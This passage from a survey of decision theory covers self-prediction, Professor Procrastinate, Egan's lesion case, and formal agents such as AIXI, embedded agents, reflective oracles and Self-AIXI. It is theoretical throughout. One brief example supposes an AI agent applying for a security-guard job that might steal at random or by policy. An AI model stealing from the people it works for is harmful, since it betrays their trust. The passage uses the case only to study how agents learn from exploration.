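Hedden thinks the problem lies in how the professor's options are described. He notes that Jackson and Pargetter's reply works only if "ought" depends on what the professor would in fact do, which the professor can change by writing. It fails if "ought" depends on what the professor now believes he would do, because nothing he does later can change what he believes now.

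On Hedden's view, the professor's options are the decisions he can make now, so there is only one set to compare. If q is 0.2, deciding to accept while leaving open whether to write has an expected utility of −6, deciding to accept and not write has about −10, and deciding to decline has 0. On Bratman's account of decisions, he can't decide to accept and write, because he believes he wouldn't carry it out. Even if he could, that decision would have a low expected utility for the same reason. So he ought to decide to decline. The first two of Chisholm's statements are false, because neither writing the review nor making the conditional true is an option for him.

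This does not clear the professor of all criticism. If he really is weak-willed, he cannot control his later self, which may itself be a failure of rationality. If he has overcome his weakness but his past conduct still makes him doubt himself, the criticism applies to his past self. If he has no good evidence that he would procrastinate, his belief that he would is at fault. Hedden thinks the professor is beyond criticism only if he has good but misleading evidence that he would procrastinate, and that evidence is not the result of past irrationality.

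An unfounded doubt can last a long time, however, because a professor who wrongly puts q at 0.4 will decline every invitation and so never test that estimate.

### Predicting the choice one is making

The professor can assign a probability to later writing the review, but it is less clear that he can assign one to accepting the invitation while he is deciding whether to accept it. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes two theses. The weak thesis is that an agent can't assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any of the options it is choosing between. The strong thesis, which Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend, is that it can't assign those options any probability at all.

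In Spohn's argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, a credence is the price at which the agent would buy or sell a bet, as a fraction of what the bet returns. Someone with a credence of 0.45 in rain would pay 90 for a bet that returns 200 if it rains. Suppose a diner prefers white wine to red by 4 units of utility. A bet that costs 10 and returns 15 if she drinks red would gain her 5, which outweighs her preference for white, so she should take it and drink red. A bet that costs 4 and returns 6 would gain her only 2, so she should refuse it and drink white. The price is two thirds of the return in both cases, but she should accept only the first bet, so no ratio of price to return can represent her credence that she will drink red.

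Rabinowicz replies that betting on red is not the same as deciding to drink it. The diner should take the first bet only if her credence that she would follow through is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If she follows through, she ends up 1 better off than if she had drunk white without betting, but if she bets and then drinks white, she loses 10. Spohn's argument seems to assume that she is certain to act rationally, but that would make her certain of her choice, which even the weak thesis rules out.

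Without this assumption, the argument is only that offering a bet changes how likely she is to drink red, so bets can't measure that likelihood. Rabinowicz objects that the same reasoning would rule out credences about later choices, which Levi explicitly allows. For example, offering the professor a large bet on his finishing the review would also make him more likely to finish it.

Levi's own argument is that credences about one's options would leave a theory of choice with nothing to do.

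1. An option is not open to an agent that is certain it won't take it.
2. If an agent has credences about its options, it must give a credence of zero to every option that is worse than the best.
3. Only the best options would then be open to it, so the rules of rational choice could never exclude anything.

Levi thinks the rules must sometimes exclude something, so he rejects the credences. He supports the second step with another bet. If the diner bets 1 on white wine and gets back only 1 when she drinks it, "bet and drink white" is as good for her as just drinking white. Levi infers that she would accept such a bet, which implies that she is certain that she will drink white. But Rabinowicz points out that being willing to do two things together does not imply being willing to do one of them alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate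 without changing lanes. If the diner has a 10% chance of drinking red, the bet by itself loses 0.1 on average. Rabinowicz adds that if she liked both wines equally, Levi's reasoning would give each a probability of 1.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, disputes other steps in the argument. A rational agent need not be certain that it is rational. Even if it were certain of choosing the best option, it might not have worked out which option that was, and agents often deliberate to find that out. Someone who is certain that she won't order white wine is still able to order it. And a diner who chooses between two wines by tossing a fair coin should give each a probability of one half.

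The strong thesis also has odd consequences. Hájek would have to lose his credence about tonight's wine when he began to deliberate and regain it when he finished, although he had learned nothing that justified either change. He would also lose credences about other matters. If he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he could not have a credence about whether she will worry.

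In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi replied to Rabinowicz that he and Spohn had claimed that such credences play no useful role in deliberation, not that they were incoherent without further assumptions. Liu and Price instead defend a version of the thesis by appealing to people's special access to their own present states of mind.

A credence about a choice can't replace the choice. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. Your prediction that you will go rests on evidence, whereas a decision to go would rest on your reasons for walking. Baker argues that only certainty from a source other than deliberation, such as a brain scan or an oracle, makes it irrational to go on deliberating. The professor's poor record doesn't give him that kind of certainty, so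 he can still consider his reasons for writing, and doing so may finally get him to write. Predicting one's own act causes a further difficulty for agents that reason by proof, known as the five-and-ten problem.

### When a choice is evidence about ability

Levi claims that an agent's credences about its own choices are useless. This is true for an ordinary contract, whose value of 2p − 1 does not depend on how likely the agent is to accept it. But that likelihood can matter when the agent's willingness to act is evidence about its ability.

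*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce, 2009) discusses an example by Andy Egan in which you are deciding whether to shoot King Alfred. Killing him would lead to a golden age worth 10, missing would lead to torture worth −10, and refraining is worth 0. Of people like you, 30% have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they always miss. The lesion also gives 70% of those who have it the nerve to shoot. People without the lesion never miss, but only 10% of them shoot.

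The example is a problem for *causal decision theory*, which ranks acts by what they would cause and ignores anything else they indicate. Schwarz illustrates this distinction in *The Mystery of Agency* with Jack, who would hire a £2,000 limousine only if he were immensely rich. Hiring one would indicate wealth but wouldn't make him rich, so he has no reason to do it. Shooting doesn't give you the lesion either, so the theory values it at 10 − 20 · P(lesion). This value changes as you come to expect that you will shoot or that you won't.

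| What you expect to do | P(lesion) | Value of shooting | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| undecided | 0.3 | 4 | 0 |
| certainly shoot | 0.75 | −5 | 0 |
| certainly refrain | 0.125 | 7.5 | 0 |

Egan claims that causal decision theory tells you to shoot and that only refraining is rational. Joyce denies both claims. He thinks you should not act on the initial value of 4, because it leaves out the evidence that you now favour shooting. This evidence raises your credence that you have the lesion, which makes shooting look worse. If you begin to favour refraining, shooting looks better again. Your opinion is stable only when P(lesion) is 1/2 and both acts are worth 0. If you still believe that 70% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it shoot, your probability of shooting is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4.

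Joyce concludes that you may rationally shoot or refrain, though you will lean towards refraining. The 0.4 is no longer a simple prediction but a measure of how strong your motive to shoot is. He admits that the figure is 0.6 if you instead hold fixed what each act indicates about the lesion, and that he has no principled argument against holding that fixed.

Many people will still find it hard to accept that shooting is permissible, since those who shoot average −5 and those who refrain get 0. A causal decision theorist can answer that these averages compare people whose hands differ in steadiness, and that refraining would not have made anyone's hands steadier. The two sides disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about its abilities, as an observer would.

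Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, study theories on which what you ought to do at a certain time sometimes depends on what you believe you will do then. They call this *decision dependence*. Shooting is self-frustrating, because expecting to shoot makes shooting look like a mistake.

An agent's confidence that it will make a particular choice can also make that choice look right. Suppose half of all agents are strong and succeed at 90% of contracts, while the rest are weak and succeed at 20%. Strong agents accept 90% of the contracts they see, and weak ones accept 10%. A success is worth 1, a failure −1, and declining 0. An agent that is sure it will accept a contract should think it is probably strong and put its chance of success at 0.83, which makes accepting worth 0.66. If it is sure it will decline, it should think it is probably weak and put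 the chance at 0.27, which makes accepting worth −0.46 and declining the better choice.

### Success that depends on confidence

In those examples, an agent's expectation changes only its evidence about its ability. Confidence can also change the ability itself. Compte and Postlewaite (2004) note in *Confidence-Enhanced Performance* that fear of failure can cause shaking and loss of concentration, which may impair performance in sport, on stage or at school.

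Let f(x) be the true chance of success of an agent whose own estimate is x. The estimate is accurate when f(x) = x. Suppose confidence helps, so that f(x) is 0.9 when x is at least 1/2 and 0.2 otherwise. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.2 are then both accurate, so calibration is no reason to prefer either, but they lead to very different results. If a contract gains 1 on success and loses 1 on failure, the confident agent accepts it and earns 0.8 on average. The unconfident agent correctly expects to lose 0.6 on average, so it declines and earns nothing.

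Let f(x) be the agent's actual chance of success when it estimates that chance as x. If f is continuous, at least one estimate is accurate, because f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1, so f(x) must equal x for some x from 0 to 1. If f jumps, there may be no accurate estimate. For example, suppose an agent gets careless and succeeds only 20% of the time when it estimates its chance of success as at least 1/2, but takes care and succeeds 90% of the time when its estimate is lower. Every estimate it could make would be wrong, as in Oakes's example of rain that depends on the forecast.

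When there are two accurate estimates, luck can determine which one an agent reaches. Suppose agents have a 0.9 chance of success when their estimate of that chance is at least 1/2, and a 0.2 chance when it is lower. After s successes in n attempts, their estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which starts at 1/2 and is below 1/2 only when they have had more failures than successes. If they all keep trying, about 91% end up with an estimate near 0.9, and the other 9% end up near 0.2 after some early failures. If they instead stop as soon as their estimate falls below 1/2, about 11% eventually stop. The agents are equally talented, but the records of those that end up near 0.2 fully support their low estimates.

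### Choosing a belief for its effects

An agent that understands this has a reason to prefer the estimate of 0.9. The agent would not be deceiving itself, because the estimate would be accurate once the agent held it. Hájek, discussing credences about one's own choices, suggests that some credences may be rational without depending on evidence, and estimates like these are plausible candidates.

But an agent that now gives itself a 0.2 chance of success can't raise that estimate to 0.9 by reasoning alone. The fact that it would succeed if it were confident is no evidence that it will succeed while it lacks confidence. As in the toxin puzzle, a reward for being in a state of mind doesn't seem to be enough to put someone in it. The agent can, however, decide to do something that would raise its confidence, such as practising on easier tasks, and can evaluate that decision with the selection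 rule in the ordinary way. If practising would raise its estimate from 0.2 to 0.9, the decision is worth 0.8 for each later contract, minus any utility lost by practising.

A belief that helps but is false is harder to justify. Compte and Postlewaite observe that people tend to remember their successes more easily than their failures. They add the effect of emotions on performance to an otherwise standard model of decision-making and find that biases in processing information can then make people better off.

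For example, suppose an agent that estimates its chance of success at x succeeds with probability f(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x. An agent that remembers everything will settle at an estimate of 60%, which is accurate. An agent that forgets half its failures will settle at an estimate of about 84% and succeed about 72% of the time. It overestimates itself by 12 percentage points, but it earns 0.44 per contract, while the accurate agent earns 0.2.

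The same bias does harm when the agent decides which contracts to accept. Suppose the agent loses 4 instead of 1 if it fails, which raises the break-even probability to 0.8. The accurate agent declines. The forgetful agent trusts its estimate of 0.84, accepts, and loses an average of 0.41. To avoid this loss while keeping the benefit of confidence, it should accept only if f(x) is at least 0.8, whatever x itself is. It would then use one estimate of its chances when choosing a contract and another when carrying it out. Rabinowicz mentions a picture of the mind that might allow this, in which the part that forms credences is partly separate from the part that makes choices.

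All of this depends on confidence improving performance. A correlation between the two would not show this, because able people have good reason to be confident. Confidence can also affect results through the tasks people take on. Barron and Gravert (2018), in *Beliefs and actions*, studied how a shift in confidence affects choices, which is a separate question from how well people carry them out. If confidence changes only which contracts an agent accepts, f is flat and there is only one accurate estimate. Raising x above that estimate can then only lead the agent to accept contracts it should decline.

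## Agents that appear in their own world model

An agent whose confidence changes its performance is part of the situation it has to predict. Most formal theories of rational agents place the agent outside the world it reasons about. The most general is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that assumes only that some computer program could generate its environment.

### AIXI

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the agent and its environment as two programs that take turns. In cycle k, the agent outputs an action a_k, and the environment returns a percept x_k, which consists of an observation and a reward r_k. The agent wants the largest total reward up to some last cycle m. It doesn't know which environment program e it faces, so it gives each one a weight of 2^(−ℓ(e)), where ℓ(e) is the program's length in bits. This weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory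 of prediction and favours simple environments, since each additional bit halves the weight. The weight of a sequence of percepts, given the agent's actions, is the total weight of the programs that would produce it:

ξ(x_1…x_m | a_1…a_m) = Σ_{e : e(a_1…a_m) = x_1…x_m} 2^(−ℓ(e)).

With the earlier actions and percepts fixed, AIXI takes the action

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{x_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{x_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{x_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ(x_1…x_m | a_1…a_m).

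Each Σ averages over what the agent might perceive next, and each max picks the best response to it.

Suppose that only two programs still fit AIXI's record (in reality there would be infinitely many). In the first, which is 50 bits long, a robot arm is strong enough to open a door. In the second, which is 52 bits long, it isn't. The first has four times the weight of the second, so AIXI's credence that the arm is strong enough is 0.8. If opening the door has a utility of 1 and a failed attempt has a utility of −1, the expected utility of trying is 0.6.

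No computer can run AIXI. It would have to consider every possible program, including some that run forever without producing an output, and no general method can identify those. Hutter defines a version limited to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. Its computing time grows in proportion to t · 2^l, and 2^l is about 10³⁰ when l is 100.

### What AIXI can learn about itself

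Hutter's two programs share only the channels for actions and percepts. Each has its own working memory, which the other can't reach, so nothing in the environment can read, damage or alter the calculation that produces AIXI's actions.

The model can still represent many of an agent's abilities. The robot's arm lies between AIXI's output and its effects, so the arm is part of the environment, and AIXI can learn how strong it is the same way it learns how heavy the door is. In the selection rule, the level of ability c becomes part of the state w, and correlations between the two need no special treatment.

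It can also represent permanent damage, but it can't always learn about the danger in time. In one of Hutter's examples, the first action determines whether the agent receives a reward of 1 or 0 in every later cycle, and which action is better depends on the environment. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't be sure of choosing well, and can't correct a mistake. An action that would destroy the robot's arm poses the same problem.

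A change to AIXI's own reasoning is harder to represent. The formula assumes that AIXI will choose the best action in every later cycle. Suppose it can accept a task today that gives a reward of 10 tomorrow if it presses the right button and −10 if it presses the wrong one. AIXI knows which button is right, so it values accepting at 10. But if someone will replace its program overnight with one that presses the right button only 30% of the time, accepting is worth −4. AIXI makes the possibilist's mistake about Professor Procrastinate by assuming that its later choices will be the best available.

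An environment program can imitate this change. In one program, the buttons stop responding to AIXI's output tonight, and the right one goes down tomorrow with probability 0.3. This gives the correct value of −4. However, AIXI would need evidence for this program before the change happened, perhaps from watching people alter other machines. It would also see no benefit in a change that improved its reasoning, because it already assumes that its reasoning is perfect. Every environment program is computable and AIXI is not, so none of these programs can exactly describe a world that contains an AIXI.

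### Agents inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls agents like AIXI *dualistic*. A real agent is *embedded*, meaning that it is part of the world, smaller than the world, and made of the same kind of material. It has no fixed boundary through which all influences must pass, and it can reason about and change itself.

The difference in size already rules out the usual form of Bayesian reasoning. A complete description of the world would include a complete description of the agent, which would be as large as the agent itself. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Savage's states, which leave out nothing relevant, are therefore too large for an embedded agent to store even one of them. (Bounded optimality avoids this problem by letting a designer outside the world choose the program.)

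If all the agent's hypotheses are simplifications, the true one is probably not among them. Even so, if a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/1,000, Bayesian updating ensures that the agent's total prediction loss never exceeds that hypothesis's by more than about 10 bits. But the agent may never become calibrated. Suppose it succeeds at half its tasks, but considers only two success rates possible, 0.4 and 0.6. Starting from even odds, it will be 98% sure of 0.6 whenever it has had ten more successes than failures, and 98% sure of 0.4 whenever it has had ten more failures than successes. It will keep swinging between these opinions however long its record grows.

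### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent wants only money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. A dualistic agent treats the payment as a function of its action, so it compares 5 with 10 and takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant show how an embedded agent that knows its own source code can take the five instead.

An agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It has the code of its universe, which pays it the value of the bill it takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one where x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

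Let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". In logic, an "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

1. Suppose there is a proof of P that is short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent finds it and takes the five, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the universe pays 5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten.
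4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this itself by studying its own code.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
6. P is therefore provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Everything the agent has proved is true, including its prediction of what it will do. The agent's mistake is to treat "if I take the ten I get 0" as information about what the ten is worth, when the sentence is true only because the agent won't take the ten. Its model of the universe is correct, and it would have taken the ten without the proof about its own action, so the fault lies in how it uses its knowledge of itself.

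An agent that uses conditional probabilities has a similar problem. If it is certain that it won't take the ten, it can't calculate the expected utility of taking it, because that would mean dividing by a probability of zero. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can have credences about the options it is considering, but an embedded agent that knows its own code may work out its choice even without trying to. More experience won't help the agent that takes the five, because it gets exactly the 5 it predicted and never sees what the ten would have paid.

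People don't seem to make this mistake. Someone who is sure of taking the ten may think she would have to be blind to take the five. Her idea of the alternative is odd, but she still makes the right choice. Demski and Garrabrant think people are doing something that nobody yet understands.

### Repairs and what they cost

The first repair is to have the agent search for the shortest proofs about what each action leads to, then take the action with the better proven outcome. In the simple universe it takes the ten, because the proof of the true payoffs is very short. But if we replace the universe with a more complicated program that pays the same amounts, that proof gets longer while the misleading one barely does, so the agent may find the misleading proof first.

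Another suggestion is to make the agent slightly uncertain about its own behaviour, since its hardware might fail. This avoids dividing by zero but doesn't ensure sensible estimates. Suppose an agent can go left for 5 or right for 10, and is sure that it will go left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. If the damage would also make it crash and lose 50, the agent calculates that going right is worth 10 − 50 = −40. It therefore goes left, and its belief that it goes right only when damaged stays true.

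The agent could instead take each action some of the time, which Demski and Garrabrant call *epsilon-exploration*. After enough similar choices, it learns from its own results what each bill is worth. An agent that picks at random 2% of the time will take the $5 bill in 1% of its choices, which costs it 5 cents per choice on average. Actions that it can't undo are a bigger problem. An agent with a 1% chance of trying something fatal in each period has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 periods.

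Exploration also has to surprise the agent, or the agent will treat exploring as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. But a surprise action can have different results from the same action taken as a settled policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The agent might still get the job if it would steal only rarely and at random, because the interviewer can't predict such a theft, but it would be turned down if it had a policy of stealing. An agent that learned about theft only from its random experiments would underestimate the harm of adopting it as a policy.

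Finally, a designer can tell the agent what each action would lead to. This works, but the designer must first separate the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of what a theory of embedded agents was supposed to explain.

### Reflective oracles

Prediction is also difficult when the world contains other agents of the same kind. In matching pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they choose different sides. If both players are programs that know each other's code, each can try to predict the other by running it. But if both do this, each run starts another, and neither program ever finishes.

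Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this loop by letting programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each query is about whether a program M outputs 1 with probability above a number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

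The random answers are what make the oracle possible. Take the agent from the last section that gets careless and succeeds only 20% of the time if it puts its chance of success at 1/2 or more, but succeeds 90% of the time otherwise. No estimate it could make was accurate. Now suppose it asks the oracle whether its chance is above 1/2, and gets careless if the answer is yes. If the oracle always answered yes, the agent's chance would be 0.2 and the answer would be wrong. If it always answered no, the chance would be 0.9, and that would be wrong too. But if it answers yes with a probability of 4/7, the agent's chance of success is

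4/7 · 0.2 + 3/7 · 0.9 = 0.5,

which is exactly the value at which the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can satisfy the rule for all such queries at once.

An agent with this oracle can maximise expected utility without running any other program. To choose between two actions, with utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

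(u(action 1) − u(action 0) + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. If the ten has a utility of 1 and the five has a utility of 0.5, the probability is 0.75, so the answer is yes and the agent takes the ten. It isn't misled by its own code because Fallenstein and colleagues assume that it already has a correct program for what each action would cause. They have therefore adopted the last of the repairs above, and their result doesn't explain how an agent could work out such a program for itself.

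They also assume that the environment is a program that uses the same oracle and always finishes. Given these assumptions, they prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, for example, each player chooses heads half the time.

An ordinary computer can't implement the oracle, and the original proof doesn't show how to construct one. But Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*. A computer can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer, though nobody can tell in general how close the latest guess is.

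Reflective oracles also make it possible to give each agent a prior that contains a *grain of truth*, a problem AIXI can't solve. Such a prior gives some probability to whatever actually produces the agent's experience, including any other agents. Adding the other agents' policies to the prior may not be enough, because changing an agent's prior may also change its policy, which the others' priors must then include. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) avoids this circularity with a class of environments defined by programs with access to a reflective oracle. The best policy for a suitable prior over this class is computable with the oracle, so equally powerful agents can appear in one another's hypotheses.

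Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian agents with such priors come close to a Nash equilibrium when they play a known game repeatedly. If the agents must also learn the rules of the game, the proof requires them to use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts for a while as if it were true.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI works out the best possible future and assumes that it will carry it out. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent, Self-AIXI, that predicts its later actions from its past ones. Let h be its history, ω(π | h) its credence that it is following policy π, and w(e | h) its credence that it is in environment e. It values an action a at

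Q(h,a) = Σ_π Σ_e ω(π | h) · w(e | h) · Q_{π,e}(h,a),

where Q_{π,e}(h,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking a in environment e and following π afterwards. It then takes the action with the highest value. The choice becomes part of its history, and so changes its prediction of what it will do next.

Self-AIXI is therefore an actualist. If it had a credence of 0.3 that it would write Professor Procrastinate's review, it would value accepting the invitation at −4 and decline, whereas AIXI would value accepting at 10.

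Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference between the value Self-AIXI achieves and the value AIXI would achieve shrinks to zero. Both values are averages over the environments the agent considers possible. The proof requires that the true environment is among these, that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, and that the agent is "sensible off-policy". The last condition means roughly that the agent's predicted conduct after an action it avoids is not much further from the best possible than its predicted conduct after the actions it takes.

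The professor's case shows why the last assumption matters. If Self-AIXI accepted the invitation, it would compare writing with not writing, see that writing was better, and write. Its credence of 0.3 is therefore wrong, but it never tests that credence because it declines every invitation, as a professor with an unfounded doubt about himself would. Catt and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that their assumption holds except in some exotic cases.

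*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) argues that the original proof relies on unjustified assumptions, and repairs it by having Self-AIXI act at random a small fraction of the time. The professor would then occasionally accept an invitation, find himself writing the review, and raise his estimate. The revised theorem guarantees only near-optimal results, because the agent never stops exploring. Catt and colleagues had also left open which classes of policies would include Self-AIXI's own. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

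Self-AIXI is as uncomputable as AIXI when it uses the widest classes of environments and policies. Catt and colleagues tested computable approximations of both in five simple environments. The approximation of Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in the other two.

### Predicting oneself and the world together

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Each of the agent's hypotheses, called a *universe*, describes the agent and its surroundings together, and the agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts. Because it has one joint distribution, like P(w,c) in the selection rule, what it learns about itself can change its beliefs about the world.

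An agent's presence in its own world model matters most when other agents resemble it. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Let r be an agent's credence that its copy will make the same choice. Cooperating is then worth 3r and refusing is worth r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r, so cooperating is better if r is above 5/7. A causal decision theorist would refuse whatever r is, because its choice has no effect on the copy. The reasoning of Meulemans and colleagues implies that the would-be assassin of King Alfred should not shoot, because deciding to shoot would be evidence of trembling hands.

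If the agent's prior contains a grain of truth, its predictions converge to the true probabilities, even in a world that keeps changing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a group of such agents then approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about itself. To show that the grain of truth is possible, they prove the existence of a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use that same predictor. This predictor, an alternative to reflective oracles, covers all computable universes and starts from Solomonoff's weighting, so it too is an ideal that no one could run as a program.

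The equilibrium is subjective because convergence applies to the events that actually occur and doesn't correct an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues need further conditions to show that the agents approach an equilibrium based on their actual similarity.

### Exact self-knowledge and calibrated estimates

Even with a reflective oracle, an agent can't always find its exact probability of doing something. It can ask the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, and ten such questions narrow the probability to within 1/1,000. But if the probability exactly equals one of the values it asks about, the oracle's answer may be random. Wyeth and colleagues explain that this randomness prevents a program from finding out precisely what it will do and then doing the opposite.

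*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a predictor that is one of its own hypotheses, and derives a calibration property that holds for every possible sequence of outcomes. The argument compares the predictor with rules that correct its forecasts. Any such rule's total advantage, in bits, is at most the length of its program plus a constant. Suppose the predictor kept giving forecasts near 0.7 for events that happened half the time. A rule that lowered those forecasts to 0.5 would gain about 0.13 bits per forecast on average. If the limit for this rule were 50 bits, the predictor could make the mistake only about 400 times.

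This is consistent with Oakes's proof that no prior is guaranteed to be calibrated whatever happens, because Kusum's rules must work from approximations of the forecasts. They therefore can't change abruptly at an exact value, as the chance of rain does in Oakes's example.

The predictor can also learn part of a pattern without learning the rest. If every second bit repeats the one before it, Kusum's predictor learns to predict those bits even if no program could generate the others. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to do this. In the same way, an agent could estimate its chance of success on each task without knowing how its clients choose the tasks, as long as its success follows a computable pattern.

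An agent can have exact knowledge and perfect calibration and still fail the five-and-ten problem. The agent that takes the five predicts its choice and its payment correctly every time, so its record is perfectly calibrated. To find out what the ten is worth, it has to take the ten or use a model of the payment that leaves out its prediction of its own choice.
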